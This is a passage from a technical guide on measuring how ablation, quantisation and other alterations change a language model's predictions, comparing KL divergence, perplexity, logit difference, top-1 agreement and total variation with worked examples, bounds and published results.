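Error bars also depend on how positions are grouped into documents. Neighbouring positions share most of their context, so 1,000 positions from 20 documents carry much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Park and colleagues therefore bootstrap over whole examples. To see how much their reported ratio varied, they drew 240 examples at random, with replacement, from their 240, recomputed the ratio, and repeated this 2,000 times.

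Park and colleagues' results also show how much a few positions can affect the mean. They compared models of different sizes, not an ablated model with its original, but they used teacher forcing and computed KL over the full vocabulary. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 240 questions with the relevant documents in view, and other models then read its answers. Over 17,012 positions, a 7-billion-parameter model with the same documents had a mean KL of 0.2885 nats from the larger one, excluding the special token that ends each answer. Including that token raises the mean to 0.337. If each answer has one such token, then 1.4% of the positions supply about 16% of the total divergence, at roughly 3.8 nats each. For the 32-billion-parameter model without the documents, including the token raises the mean only from 0.6869 to 0.689. The choice of which positions to score can therefore change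 the comparison between two models as well as the individual figures. Park and colleagues leave out the end token because it mainly measures whether a model stops at exactly the same point.

High values often cluster on particular kinds of token. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a reasoning model at 16-bit precision with a 3-bit quantised version, so it tests compression rather than ablation. The largest average divergences came at words where the reasoning can change course, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", while quantisation barely changed the sampling of tokens used in calculations. In the quantised model's own writing, the ratio of hesitation tokens to mathematical ones rose from 0.57 to 1.15. Part of the clustering may come from the method, because the experiment grouped positions by the token that the quantised model had sampled.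 If quantisation makes "Wait" more likely at some positions, the "Wait" group will tend to include those positions, where the two models differ.

The positions with the highest KL are not always the important ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for behavioural differences between pairs of models at the positions where they disagreed most. It scored each position by dividing the KL by the sum of the two distributions' entropies (a measure of how spread out each one is). The highest scores mostly reflected formatting, such as whether a model wrote headings with hash marks or in bold. The positions with the highest KL are still worth reading, but a person has to judge whether the differences there matter.

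### Keeping only the top tokens

The sum in the definition runs over the whole vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens at four bytes each, one distribution takes up 600 kilobytes, and 10,000 positions take up 6 gigabytes. Running both models side by side avoids storing all this, because each pair of distributions can be discarded once its KL is computed. Anyone who stores the intact model's predictions for later, or gets them from a service that returns only the most likely tokens, has to use truncated distributions. The model-diffing experiment, for example, approximated KL from the top 20 log-probabilities.

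The safest way to truncate is to keep the intact model's top $k$ tokens and pool everything else into a single extra "token":

$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \sum_{v \in \text{top } k} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + p_{\text{rest}} \log \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{q_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $p_{\text{rest}}$ and $q_{\text{rest}}$ are the probabilities that the two models leave for all other tokens. Keeping only A in the running example gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201, a little below the full 0.0231. The pooled figure never exceeds the true one. The amount it misses is $p_{\text{rest}}$ times the divergence within the pooled tokens, which is usually small when the top $k$ cover nearly all of p.

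Two shortcuts work less well. Dropping the remainder leaves only A's term, 0.109, which is almost five times too large, and the result would have been negative if the ablation had raised A's probability. Rescaling the top $k$ probabilities to sum to 1 avoids negative values but ignores any probability that leaves the top $k$. Suppose the top 20 tokens hold 95% of the intact model's probability, and an ablation halves each of their probabilities and spreads the rest over the other tokens in the vocabulary. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero, while the pooled version gives 0.54 nats.

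Pooling requires the ablated model's probabilities for the intact model's top tokens. If a service returns only the top 20 tokens for each model, some of the intact model's top tokens may be missing from the ablated model's list. The missing tokens are likely to be the ones that the ablation affected most.

### Perplexity change and logit difference

Perplexity is easier to compute than KL because it needs only the probability of the token that comes next in the text. The change in log-perplexity after an ablation is the average, over positions, of log(p(y)/q(y)), where y is that next token. In the running example, this log ratio is 0.182 (a loss) if y is A, −0.288 (a gain) if y is B, and 0 if y is C.

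The average therefore depends on the text, while the KL here is 0.0231 regardless. If A, B and C follow this context 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, as the intact model predicts, log-perplexity rises by 0.0231, exactly the KL. If they follow it 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, as the ablated model predicts, log-perplexity falls by 0.0239. Somewhere between those two cases it doesn't change.

Dutta and colleagues found evidence of this cancellation in quantised models. They plotted the change in log-probability for each token of WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, under four quantisation schemes. The quantised models' values looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added. Symmetric noise of any size leaves perplexity unchanged, but the model's generated text gets worse as the noise grows. They therefore recommend reporting KL alongside perplexity.

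KL and perplexity sometimes lead to similar choices. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) tests several measures for selecting which layers to patch between a small student model and its larger teacher. Perplexity did about as well as KL on classification tasks, and KL gave the most consistent results across models, especially on text generation tasks. According to the paper, the two should be close when the teacher is strong, since a strong teacher's predictions resemble the text itself. They are probably also close for ablations that do serious damage, because most predictions then get worse and few improve to offset the losses. The case for KL is strongest for small ablations and for those that improve predictions on some tokens while worsening them on others.

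Sampling estimates of KL also use the log-ratio at a single token. In the running example, drawing one token from p gives 0.182 with probability 0.6, −0.288 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so 30% of the estimates are negative. Many reinforcement-learning libraries correct for this by adding q(y)/p(y) − 1 to each sample. The three values become 0.016, 0.046 and 0. None is negative, and their average under p is still 0.0231. Amini and colleagues show that the corrected estimate can still have unbounded variance, because q(y)/p(y) can be very large for a token that the intact model rarely picks. At a single position, summing over the vocabulary gives the exact KL, so sampling is unnecessary. An experimenter who borrows a "KL" function from reinforcement-learning code should therefore check whether it computes that sum or a sampling estimate.

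Logit difference measures the model's preference for one chosen answer over another, rather than changes across the whole distribution. Zhang and Nanda use sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of the correct continuation, "Mary". A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change this difference, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between the two people. Such a head does affect KL. If an ablation raises the logits of both A and B by 1 in the running example, the difference between them stays the same, but KL is 0.035 nats, more than for the original ablation.

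Logit difference also has a sign, so it distinguishes components that help with the answer from those that hinder it, as some heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that harmful components make it hard to judge a proposed circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs a task. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's logit difference and so look complete. KL would show that its predictions differ from the full model's. Logit difference can also mislead when a patch pushes all predictions towards uniform, because this can improve it by lowering the wrong answer's logit. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but they advise computing several, since this takes little extra work.

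A study can use logit difference and KL for different purposes. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. He used logit difference to find internal features that contribute to the name task. He then set each feature to zero and measured the mean KL of the full distribution to check whether the feature also affected predictions beyond the two names. The KL results mostly agreed in direction with his other comparisons of the two versions, but for the name task they reversed in one of three training runs of the tool that extracts the features, so they are weak evidence on their own.

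### How large is a large KL?

A mean KL of 0.05 is hard to judge on its own. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measures the divergence between many pairs of models by a single method and reports it in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) estimates KL without computing it at each position. It records the log-probability that each model assigns to each of the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For any two models, it takes the difference between their log-probabilities on each passage and uses half the variance of these differences as the estimate of KL. This is the small-change form again, applied to whole passages instead of single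 tokens. Dividing the estimate by the average passage length of 972 bytes and by ln 2 converts it to bits per byte.

| Pair of models compared | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 |
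| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Different sizes in one family | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the text at about 0.71 bits per byte, so the gap between two random seeds is about a sixth of that. The training and seed comparisons use the Pythia models, the quantisation rows use 50 popular models, and the fine-tuning row uses 66 pairs. Sampling error is small. On a fresh set of 10,000 passages from the same source, the divergences between checkpoints of one model correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text.

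The quantisation rows are surprising because, by this measure, a typical model is further from its own 8-bit copy than two models trained from different seeds are from each other, and 4-bit quantisation is hardly worse than 8-bit. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, four times the divergence that Park and colleagues found between models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The texts and models differ, but such a large divergence is hard to believe when quantisation usually has almost no effect on test accuracy.

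One possible explanation is that the variance across passages also picks up shifts that persist through a passage. Suppose one model gives every token 0.1 nats more log-probability than the other in half the passages, and 0.1 nats less in the rest. These differences correspond to a per-position KL of about 0.005 nats. Over a passage of 250 tokens, they add up to 25 nats in either direction, and half the variance across passages, divided by the 250 tokens, is 1.25 nats per token. Kishino and colleagues find that quantisation shifts models in a consistent direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.98 within three model families (1 would mean identical directions). The table is therefore a good guide to which differences are larger by this method, but its values are not directly comparable with a mean KL from teacher forcing.

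Their closest comparison to an ablation is between layers. They apply a model's final read-out to the output of an earlier layer, which has the same effect as deleting every layer above it. Comparing the last two layers therefore shows the effect of deleting only the final layer. The resulting divergence was 1.3 bits per byte for Llama-2-7B and 8.6 for Mistral-7B, although both models have 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. So the same ablation can have very different effects on two similar models, and a KL that is large for one may be ordinary for the other.

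## Top-1 agreement and its relation to KL divergence

Top-1 agreement is the share of scored positions at which the intact and ablated models have the same most likely token:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_t(v) = \arg\max_v q_t(v)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of scored positions, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two top tokens match and 0 if they don't. In the running example, A is the most likely token under both p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the position counts as an agreement. A position where the top tokens differ is a top-1 change, and the change rate is one minus the agreement. An agreement of 97% means that the top token changed at 3 of every 100 positions, which is easier to picture than a KL divergence in nats.

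Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, used both measures to study distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". They used average top-1 agreement and average predictive KL to measure fidelity, which they distinguished from the student's accuracy on new data. Most of their networks classified images, so they averaged over images instead of positions in a text. Felicio notes that researchers who compressed the language model BERT defined a similar pair of measures the same year, called label loyalty and probability loyalty.

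In their experiments, when the student and teacher had the same architecture, giving the student more data on which to imitate the teacher increased its fidelity but lowered its accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the opposite tendency on small datasets, where students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation.

Stanton and colleagues also warn that two models can agree often without one having learned anything from the other. Suppose three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and strongest can agree on at most 60% of the examples, while the middle and strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. To correct for this, they also measured the teacher's agreement with a student that had learned from a different teacher.

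Ablation studies have the same problem, because much of any text is easy to predict. Almost any working model predicts "America" after "the United States of", so an ablated model can be much worse than the intact one and still agree with it at most positions. Whether 90% agreement is high depends on the text and on how often other ablated models agree with the intact one on that text.

### What a matching top token can hide

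Consider a position with only two plausible tokens. If the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the ablated model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes. The KL divergence is tiny:

0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0008 nats.

Now suppose that the intact model is nearly certain, with (0.99, 0.01), and the ablation reduces this to (0.51, 0.49). The top token stays the same, but the divergence is more than 700 times larger:

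0.99 × ln(0.99/0.51) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.49) = 0.618 nats.

Which of these ablations matters more depends on how the model will generate text. In the near-tie case, the ablation changes the token that greedy decoding picks but hardly affects sampling at a temperature of 1. In the near-certain case, greedy decoding still picks the same token, but sampling produces the second token about half the time instead of once in a hundred.

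Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a similar loss of confidence in a real ablation. Xu gave OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, 500 prompts of the same form as the John and Mary sentence in the previous section, and replaced the outputs of five attention heads that attend to the giver's name with their average values. The share of prompts on which the right name was the most likely token barely changed from 58.6%. But the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so the typical odds in favour of the right name fell from about 52:1 to about 2.6:1.

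Xu measured accuracy, not agreement with the intact model, so predictions that ablation corrected could have offset predictions it made wrong. The experiment still shows that a measure based only on the top token can miss most of what a group of heads does. Xu recommends reporting logit difference alongside top-1 accuracy for models of this kind.

Top-1 agreement also doesn't measure gains in confidence. If an ablation changes the running example's p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), A is still the top token, but B and C have almost no probability left, and KL is 1.87 nats. KL has no upper limit even with perfect agreement, because it grows without bound as the ablated model's probability for B approaches zero.

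### Total variation and the margin

A limit does exist in the other direction, because a top-1 change requires some minimum amount of divergence. The easiest way to derive it is through total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

In the running example A loses 0.1 and B gains 0.1, so total variation is 0.1. The factor of one half keeps the formula from counting the same probability twice, once when A loses it and once when B gains it. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, chose total variation as their main measure for quantised models because it is the fraction of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation is also the probability that the two models sample different tokens when their random draws are coordinated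 to match as often as possible.

The minimum depends on the margin, which is the intact model's probability for its first choice minus that for its second. Let $i$ be the intact model's top token and $j$ the ablated model's, and suppose they differ. The ablated model gives $j$ at least as much probability as $i$, so $q(j) - q(i)$ is not negative, and adding it to $p(i) - p(j)$ cannot make that difference smaller:

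$$\text{margin} \;\le\; p(i) - p(j) \;\le\; [p(i) - q(i)] + [q(j) - p(j)]$$

The first bracket is how much probability token $i$ lost, and the second is how much token $j$ gained. Total variation equals the sum of all the losses, and also the sum of all the gains, so neither bracket can be larger than it, and the margin is at most twice the total variation. The top token can therefore change only if total variation is at least half the margin. Felicio proves the result this way.

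The running example has a margin of 0.3, so changing the top token would require a total variation of at least 0.15. The ablation moved only 0.1 of the probability, and no ablation that moved that amount could have changed the top token. Moving exactly 0.15 from A to B would leave them tied at 0.45, so the bound cannot be tighter.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about KL. In the form given in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so KL is at least twice the square of total variation. The proof starts by separating the tokens whose probability fell from those whose probability did not. Pooling tokens never increases KL, as with the truncated distributions in the previous section, so the inequality only needs to be proved for two outcomes.

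Suppose that the intact model gives the first group a total probability of $a$ and the ablated model gives it $b$. The gap $a - b$ is then the total variation. As $b$ varies, the two-outcome KL minus $2(a-b)^2$ has the slope

$$(b - a)\left(\frac{1}{b(1-b)} - 4\right)$$

Since $b(1-b)$ is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until $b$ reaches $a$, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. Combining the two results gives

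$$\text{top-1 change} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{TV} \ge \frac{\text{margin}}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{KL} \ge \frac{\text{margin}^2}{2}$$

| Intact → ablated | Margin | TV needed for a change | Actual TV | KL needed for a change | Actual KL | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) → (0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | changes |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) → (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.023 | stays |
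| (0.99, 0.01) → (0.51, 0.49) | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.618 | stays |

In the last row, KL is well above the minimum required for the top token to change, yet the top token stays the same. Reaching that minimum is necessary for a change but not sufficient. Total variation is 0.48, just below the 0.49 required, so it rules out a change here, while KL does not.

The bound also limits the change rate over a whole text. For any threshold $h$, the change rate is at most the share of positions with a margin below $h$, plus twice the mean total variation divided by $h$. At a position with a margin of at least $h$, the top token can change only if the total variation there is at least $h/2$, and by Markov's inequality the share of such positions is at most the second term. For example, if 10% of positions have margins below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.01, at most 20% of the top tokens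 can have changed.

In Felicio's data, the change rate was typically 16% of this bound, so the bound is useful as a guarantee but greatly overestimates how many tokens will change.

### The case of a confident model

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, derive a bound for confident predictions. They test whether a document influenced a model's answer by removing the document from the context, rather than a component from the model. They wanted to measure this influence by KL divergence, but their software did not provide token probabilities, so they compared the wording of the answers with and without the document. They then needed to know what a changed answer implies about KL.

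They assume greedy decoding and a model that gives its top token a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every step until the answers diverge. At the step where the two answers first differ, the model has read the same words of its answer in both conditions, and they show that

$$\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)^2$$

This is a special case of the margin bound. If the top token has probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the runner-up has at most $\varepsilon$, so the margin is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Half the squared margin is then at least $2(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon)^2$. With a top probability of 0.9, changing the top token requires a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats.

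As the intact model approaches certainty, the bound from Pinsker's inequality approaches 0.5 nats. The true minimum approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the original top token must fall from a probability near 1 to at most one half. The bound is a little loose here, as it often is for large changes.

Faizan and Alharthi also show that the converse fails. If a two-token distribution changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), greedy decoding still gives the same token. (They print the KL for this example as 0.092 nats, but the formula gives 0.226.) Someone who can see only a model's greedy output can therefore treat a changed token as evidence of a minimum divergence, but can learn little from an unchanged token about whether the model was affected.

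### Higher agreement with a larger divergence

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Starts before RL* that the two measures can also rank whole models differently. They compared two ways for an 8-billion-parameter model to learn from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. One student learned to reproduce the teacher's solutions. The other wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's full next-token distribution at each point in them.

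They measured the distance from the teacher with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their average. Unlike KL, it is symmetric and never infinite. In the running example, it is 0.0059 nats, about a quarter of the KL.

| Student | Top-1 agreement with teacher | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Text, trained on the teacher's solutions | 94.25% | 0.01720 |
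| Text, trained on the teacher's distributions | 93.82% | 0.01468 |
| Vision-language, trained on the teacher's solutions | 83.88% | 0.07208 |
| Vision-language, trained on the teacher's distributions (reverse KL) | 83.67% | 0.06431 |
| Vision-language, trained on the teacher's distributions (forward KL) | 83.49% | 0.06234 |

In both settings, the student that agreed more often with the teacher had the larger divergence. For the three vision-language students, which take images as well as text, the two measures give opposite rankings.

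A likely reason is that a written solution shows the student which token the teacher chose but not how close the alternatives were in probability. The student trained on solutions was much more certain at words such as "so", "however" and "suppose", where its average entropy was 0.24 nats, against 1.05 for the other student. It had often learned the right top token but gave too little probability to the other tokens.

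The evidence has weaknesses. Dong and colleagues scored each student on its own writing, not on a shared text, so part of the difference may come from the contexts. They also computed the divergence from only the top 20 tokens of each model, rescaled to sum to 1. The agreement gaps are under half a percentage point, and these figures have no error bars. None of the students is an ablated model. The same pattern would be worth checking for after an ablation that makes a model more confident, since such an ablation can leave most top tokens in place while removing the alternatives.

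### How KL converts into top-1 changes

Felicio measured how top-1 agreement relates to KL divergence. She made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration were four methods of quantisation, three of pruning, the removal of whole layers, and the addition of random noise to the weights. Using teacher forcing, she compared each copy with its original on school mathematics problems, exam questions or Wikipedia text, covering 54 combinations of model and text collection.

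For a given model and text, the change rate grew roughly as the square root of mean KL, because the two respond differently to a small disturbance of the logits. The disturbance shifts the gap between the top two logits in proportion to its size, and the top token changes wherever that shift reverses their order. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling the disturbance roughly doubles the number of changes but quadruples KL, as the previous section showed.

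A fourfold increase in KL therefore roughly doubles the number of top-1 changes. Felicio fitted the power separately for each combination of model and text, and the average for each text collection was between 0.48 and 0.53. More than half of the fitted powers differ reliably from 0.5, but the differences are small.

A reduction in KL can come with a proportionally smaller reduction in top-1 changes. Felicio compared Gemma models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding with ordinary Gemma models rounded to the same format. The special training reduced KL to 29–57% of its level in the ordinary models, but reduced top-1 changes only to 55–77%. The top-1 figures are close to the square roots of the KL figures, which are 54% and 75%.

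The square-root relation holds well for KL divergences from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats. Above that, it increasingly underestimates how many top tokens change, and it fails completely for the most severe alterations. Rounding weights to 2 bits gave KL divergences of 8 to 18 nats and changed 94% to 100% of the top tokens, so the change rate could hardly rise any further.

Within one model and text, the kind of alteration had little effect on the curve. Felicio fitted the curve without one kind, then used it to predict that kind's average change rate, with an error of at most 5.5%. Random noise fell on the same curve as carefully designed compression methods.

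### Why the same KL can mean different things

However, the conversion from KL to top-1 changes varied by a factor of more than four across models and texts. In Felicio's figures, a mean KL of 0.01 nats corresponds to top-1 changes at about 1.3% of positions for one combination of model and text and about 5.7% for another. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over positions before taking the square root.

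If the chance of a top-1 change grows with the square root of KL, the same mean KL produces fewer changes when it is concentrated on fewer positions. For example, two texts both have a mean KL of 0.04 nats, and the chance of a change at each position is 0.4 times the square root of its KL. In the first text, every position has a KL of 0.04, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, everywhere. In the second, a quarter of the positions have a KL of 0.16 and the rest have zero. The chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, at that quarter and zero elsewhere, so the overall change rate is 4%, half that of the first text.

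Most tokens in a worked solution to a school mathematics problem are nearly certain, so most of the divergence comes from a few uncertain ones. Felicio measured this concentration by averaging the square root of KL over positions and dividing by the square root of the mean KL. The result is 1 when KL is spread evenly and 0.5 for the concentrated text above. It was typically 0.38 on the mathematics problems and 0.75 on natural Wikipedia text, and it explained about 70% of the variation in the conversion.

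Total variation avoids the problem because, for small disturbances, it is proportional to the disturbance at each position, so its mean tracks the change rate. Across all 802 copies, the ratio of the change rate to mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.02 thus corresponds to top-1 changes at about 2% of positions, with no fitted conversion factor.

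The margin bound doesn't explain why the ratio is so close to 1, since it allows several times as many changes. Felicio's explanation starts from positions where only two tokens compete. Let $g$ be the gap between their logits, so that the top token has probability $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$. A small shift $d$ in the gap changes that probability by about $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,d$, which is the total variation at that position. If gaps of every relevant size are equally common, with density $\rho$, the mean total variation is

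$$\rho\, d \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\, dg = \frac{\rho\, d}{2}$$

The top token changes only if the gap was smaller than $d$, which is true for a fraction $\rho d$ of positions, and the shift favoured the second token, which happens half the time. The change rate is therefore also $\rho d / 2$, so the ratio is exactly 1.

Real text departs from these assumptions in two ways that largely offset each other. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, which lowers total variation relative to the number of changes, while shifts in probability among other tokens add to total variation without affecting the top choice. The ratio was 1.00 on mathematics problems and 1.21 on natural text, so the two effects do not always cancel exactly.

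To see how much this matters for comparisons, Felicio took every pair of copies whose change rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often each measure gave the smaller divergence to the copy with more changes:

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
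| Different models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

The first row describes the usual ablation study, which compares several ablations of one model on one text. Ranking them by KL gives almost the same order as ranking them by change rate. The errors arise when comparing KLs from different papers. A researcher who has kept the per-position KLs can avoid much of the problem by taking their square roots before averaging, but this is impossible with only a published mean.

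*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) also found that KL and agreement give similar results when the original model and the text stay fixed. Across 28 quantised versions of a Qwen model, mean KL and top-1 agreement, both measured on Wikipedia text, had rank correlations of −0.72 and +0.70 with average benchmark score. For 41 versions of a second model, Devstral, the correlations were −0.86 and +0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, neither measure was significantly correlated with the scores, so switching between them would not have helped to choose the best version.

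### Limits of the evidence for ablation

Felicio's study is a single-author preprint about compression. The alteration it tests that is closest to ablation is layer removal, which accounts for only 24 of the 802 copies. Removing layers changed about 5.5% fewer top tokens than the common curve predicted from the KL divergence. That error is small, but layer removal was the only kind of alteration whose departure from the curve remained statistically significant after correcting for the nine comparisons.

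Some of Felicio's own predictions failed too. Before generating a new collection of Python code, she registered five predictions for three models, and later registered the same predictions for five more models. In all eight models, the power stayed close to one half and the ratio to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. But the prediction that every kind of alteration would stay within 5.5% of one KL curve failed in all eight, with errors of up to 43%. Two other predictions about KL failed in at least half of the models.

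A second registered test used three new models, including copies compressed with widely used software. The ratio of the change rate to total variation stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 compressed copies. It fell to a median of 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code. When Felicio used one text collection to predict the change rate on another, predictions from total variation were typically off by 10–16% and those from KL by 34–53%. The square-root relation and the near-one ratio therefore have good support for compression, but a single KL curve for all alterations does not hold for every kind of text.

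For a targeted ablation, the weakest assumption is probably that shifts go in both directions equally often. Felicio checked this for compression and found that, at positions where the top two tokens were close, about 50.4% of the shifts favoured the second token. An ablation can be far more one-sided. If a head mainly promotes the right answer, removing it will mostly shift the logits against that answer.

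In the two-token calculation, shifts that always favour the second token double the change rate to $\rho d$ while leaving total variation at $\rho d / 2$, so the ratio becomes 2. Shifts that always favour the first token produce no changes, so the ratio becomes 0. Both ablations would have the same mean total variation, and nearly the same KL if the shifts were small.

The assumption that small gaps are common can also fail on a narrow set of prompts. In Xu's experiment, the intact model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, usually by a wide margin, so there were few small gaps between the names for the ablation to reverse. Conversion factors measured on varied text are a poor guide to a test made of 500 near-identical sentences.

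Ablation researchers seldom need to convert one measure into another, because with both models they can compute KL, total variation and the number of top-1 changes in the same pass over the text. Felicio recommends counting the changes directly whenever possible. Conversion is mainly useful for interpreting published figures and for applications such as speculative decoding, where a smaller model drafts text for a larger one to check.

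KL still has an advantage when differences between ablations are small, because every position contributes to it. If the top token changes at 2% of 1,000 scored positions, agreement depends on only 20 positions. Another ablation that disturbed every logit by 10% more would change the top token at about 22 positions, a difference well within chance variation, but would raise KL by about 21%.

Recording the margin at each top-1 change also helps. Many changes at margins below 0.02 can come from disturbances too small to matter, or from numerical ties, which the next section covers. A change at a margin of 0.9 requires a total variation of at least 0.45 and a KL of at least 0.405 nats at that position. We can sometimes learn more about what the ablated component does from a handful of these large-margin changes than from hundreds of changes at near-ties, even though each counts the same towards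 top-1 agreement.

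## Keeping everything but the ablation the same

An experimenter can attribute a difference between two runs to the ablation only if the runs match in every other respect. Even a small mismatch can have a larger effect than the ablation. If someone compares the intact model with itself but computes its probabilities at temperature 1 in the first run and 2 in the second, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the running example becomes (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The KL divergence between the two is 0.045 nats, compared with 0.023 for the ablation. Top-1 agreement would not reveal the mistake, because changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely.

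### The same token IDs

Both models should read the same list of token IDs, the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so giving both models the same text doesn't guarantee the same IDs. For example, the intact model may write "12" as the two tokens "1" and "2", while the tokenizer turns the "12" in the saved reply into a single token. Every later position is then off by one, and the comparison pairs predictions of different words. Modular's *Logit comparison*, a guide to checking whether two implementations of a model give similar logits, requires identical tokens before interpreting a difference. The simplest way to ensure the tokens match is to tokenize the text once, save the IDs and feed them to both models.

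Saving the token IDs also keeps the chat template the same. The template adds special tokens that mark where each turn in a conversation begins and ends, and some templates also add a default instruction or the current date. Two copies of a model can come with slightly different templates, so localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* applies the template from the model's official release to every quantised copy, instead of the template stored in that copy's file.

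The chat template can have a large effect. When Felicio had chat models continue raw Wikipedia excerpts without one, 99–100% of the Gemma sequences and 51% of the Qwen3-4B sequences consisted mostly of repeated phrases. The exponent relating top-1 changes to KL rose from about 0.5 to 0.85 on those texts, so she discarded them and put the excerpts inside the template. Her original and compressed models at least read the same tokens. If only one of two models received the template, that difference could easily account for most of the divergence.

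Many models also expect a special start token before the text. It often serves as the attention sink, and Armstrong's results for Gemma-2-27B showed how much damage a disturbance at that position can do. The start token is easy to lose without noticing. In llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, *perplexity.cpp* measures perplexity and KL divergence. In a version packaged for Debian, one perplexity mode inserts the start token only after the model has run, so the token has no effect, whereas the code for KL divergence inserts it beforehand.

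### The same positions and context

Software usually processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens so that all have the same length. A mask keeps the real tokens from attending to this padding, and the scoring code has to exclude it too. Suppose a text of 100 tokens is followed by 300 padding tokens. If the two models agree at 90 of the real positions and at all the padding positions, including the padding gives an agreement of 390 out of 400, or 97.5%, instead of the correct 90%.

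Padding before the text can also shift the position numbers, so that the model treats the first real token as its 301st. To locate such errors when comparing implementations, Modular suggests checking where the divergence first appears. If it is present at the first generated token, it usually comes from the embeddings, the positions or the mask. If it appears only later, the cause is more likely to be the cache of earlier results or the position offset used with it.

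Both models also need the same amount of preceding text. If the intact model processes a whole document at once while the ablated model processes it in windows of 512 tokens, the ablated model lacks context that the intact one had. Even with matching windows, the first few predictions in each window are based on very little context. llama.cpp scores only the second half of each window so that the model always has some context, according to a comment in a copy of the code on Rust Digger. For a 512-token window, that leaves 255 scored positions, because the first 256 tokens serve only as context and the last has no next token in the window to predict.

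KL divergences measured at different context lengths are hard to compare. localbench scores quantised models on about 250,000 tokens of code, conversations, tool calls and other material, including documents of up to 30,000 tokens. Its KL values are higher than the 0.01 to 0.03 it cites as usual for a common 4-bit format. The usual tests use Wikipedia text with a context of about 2,048 tokens, so both the type of text and the length differ, and the effect of length alone is unknown.

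### Raw probabilities

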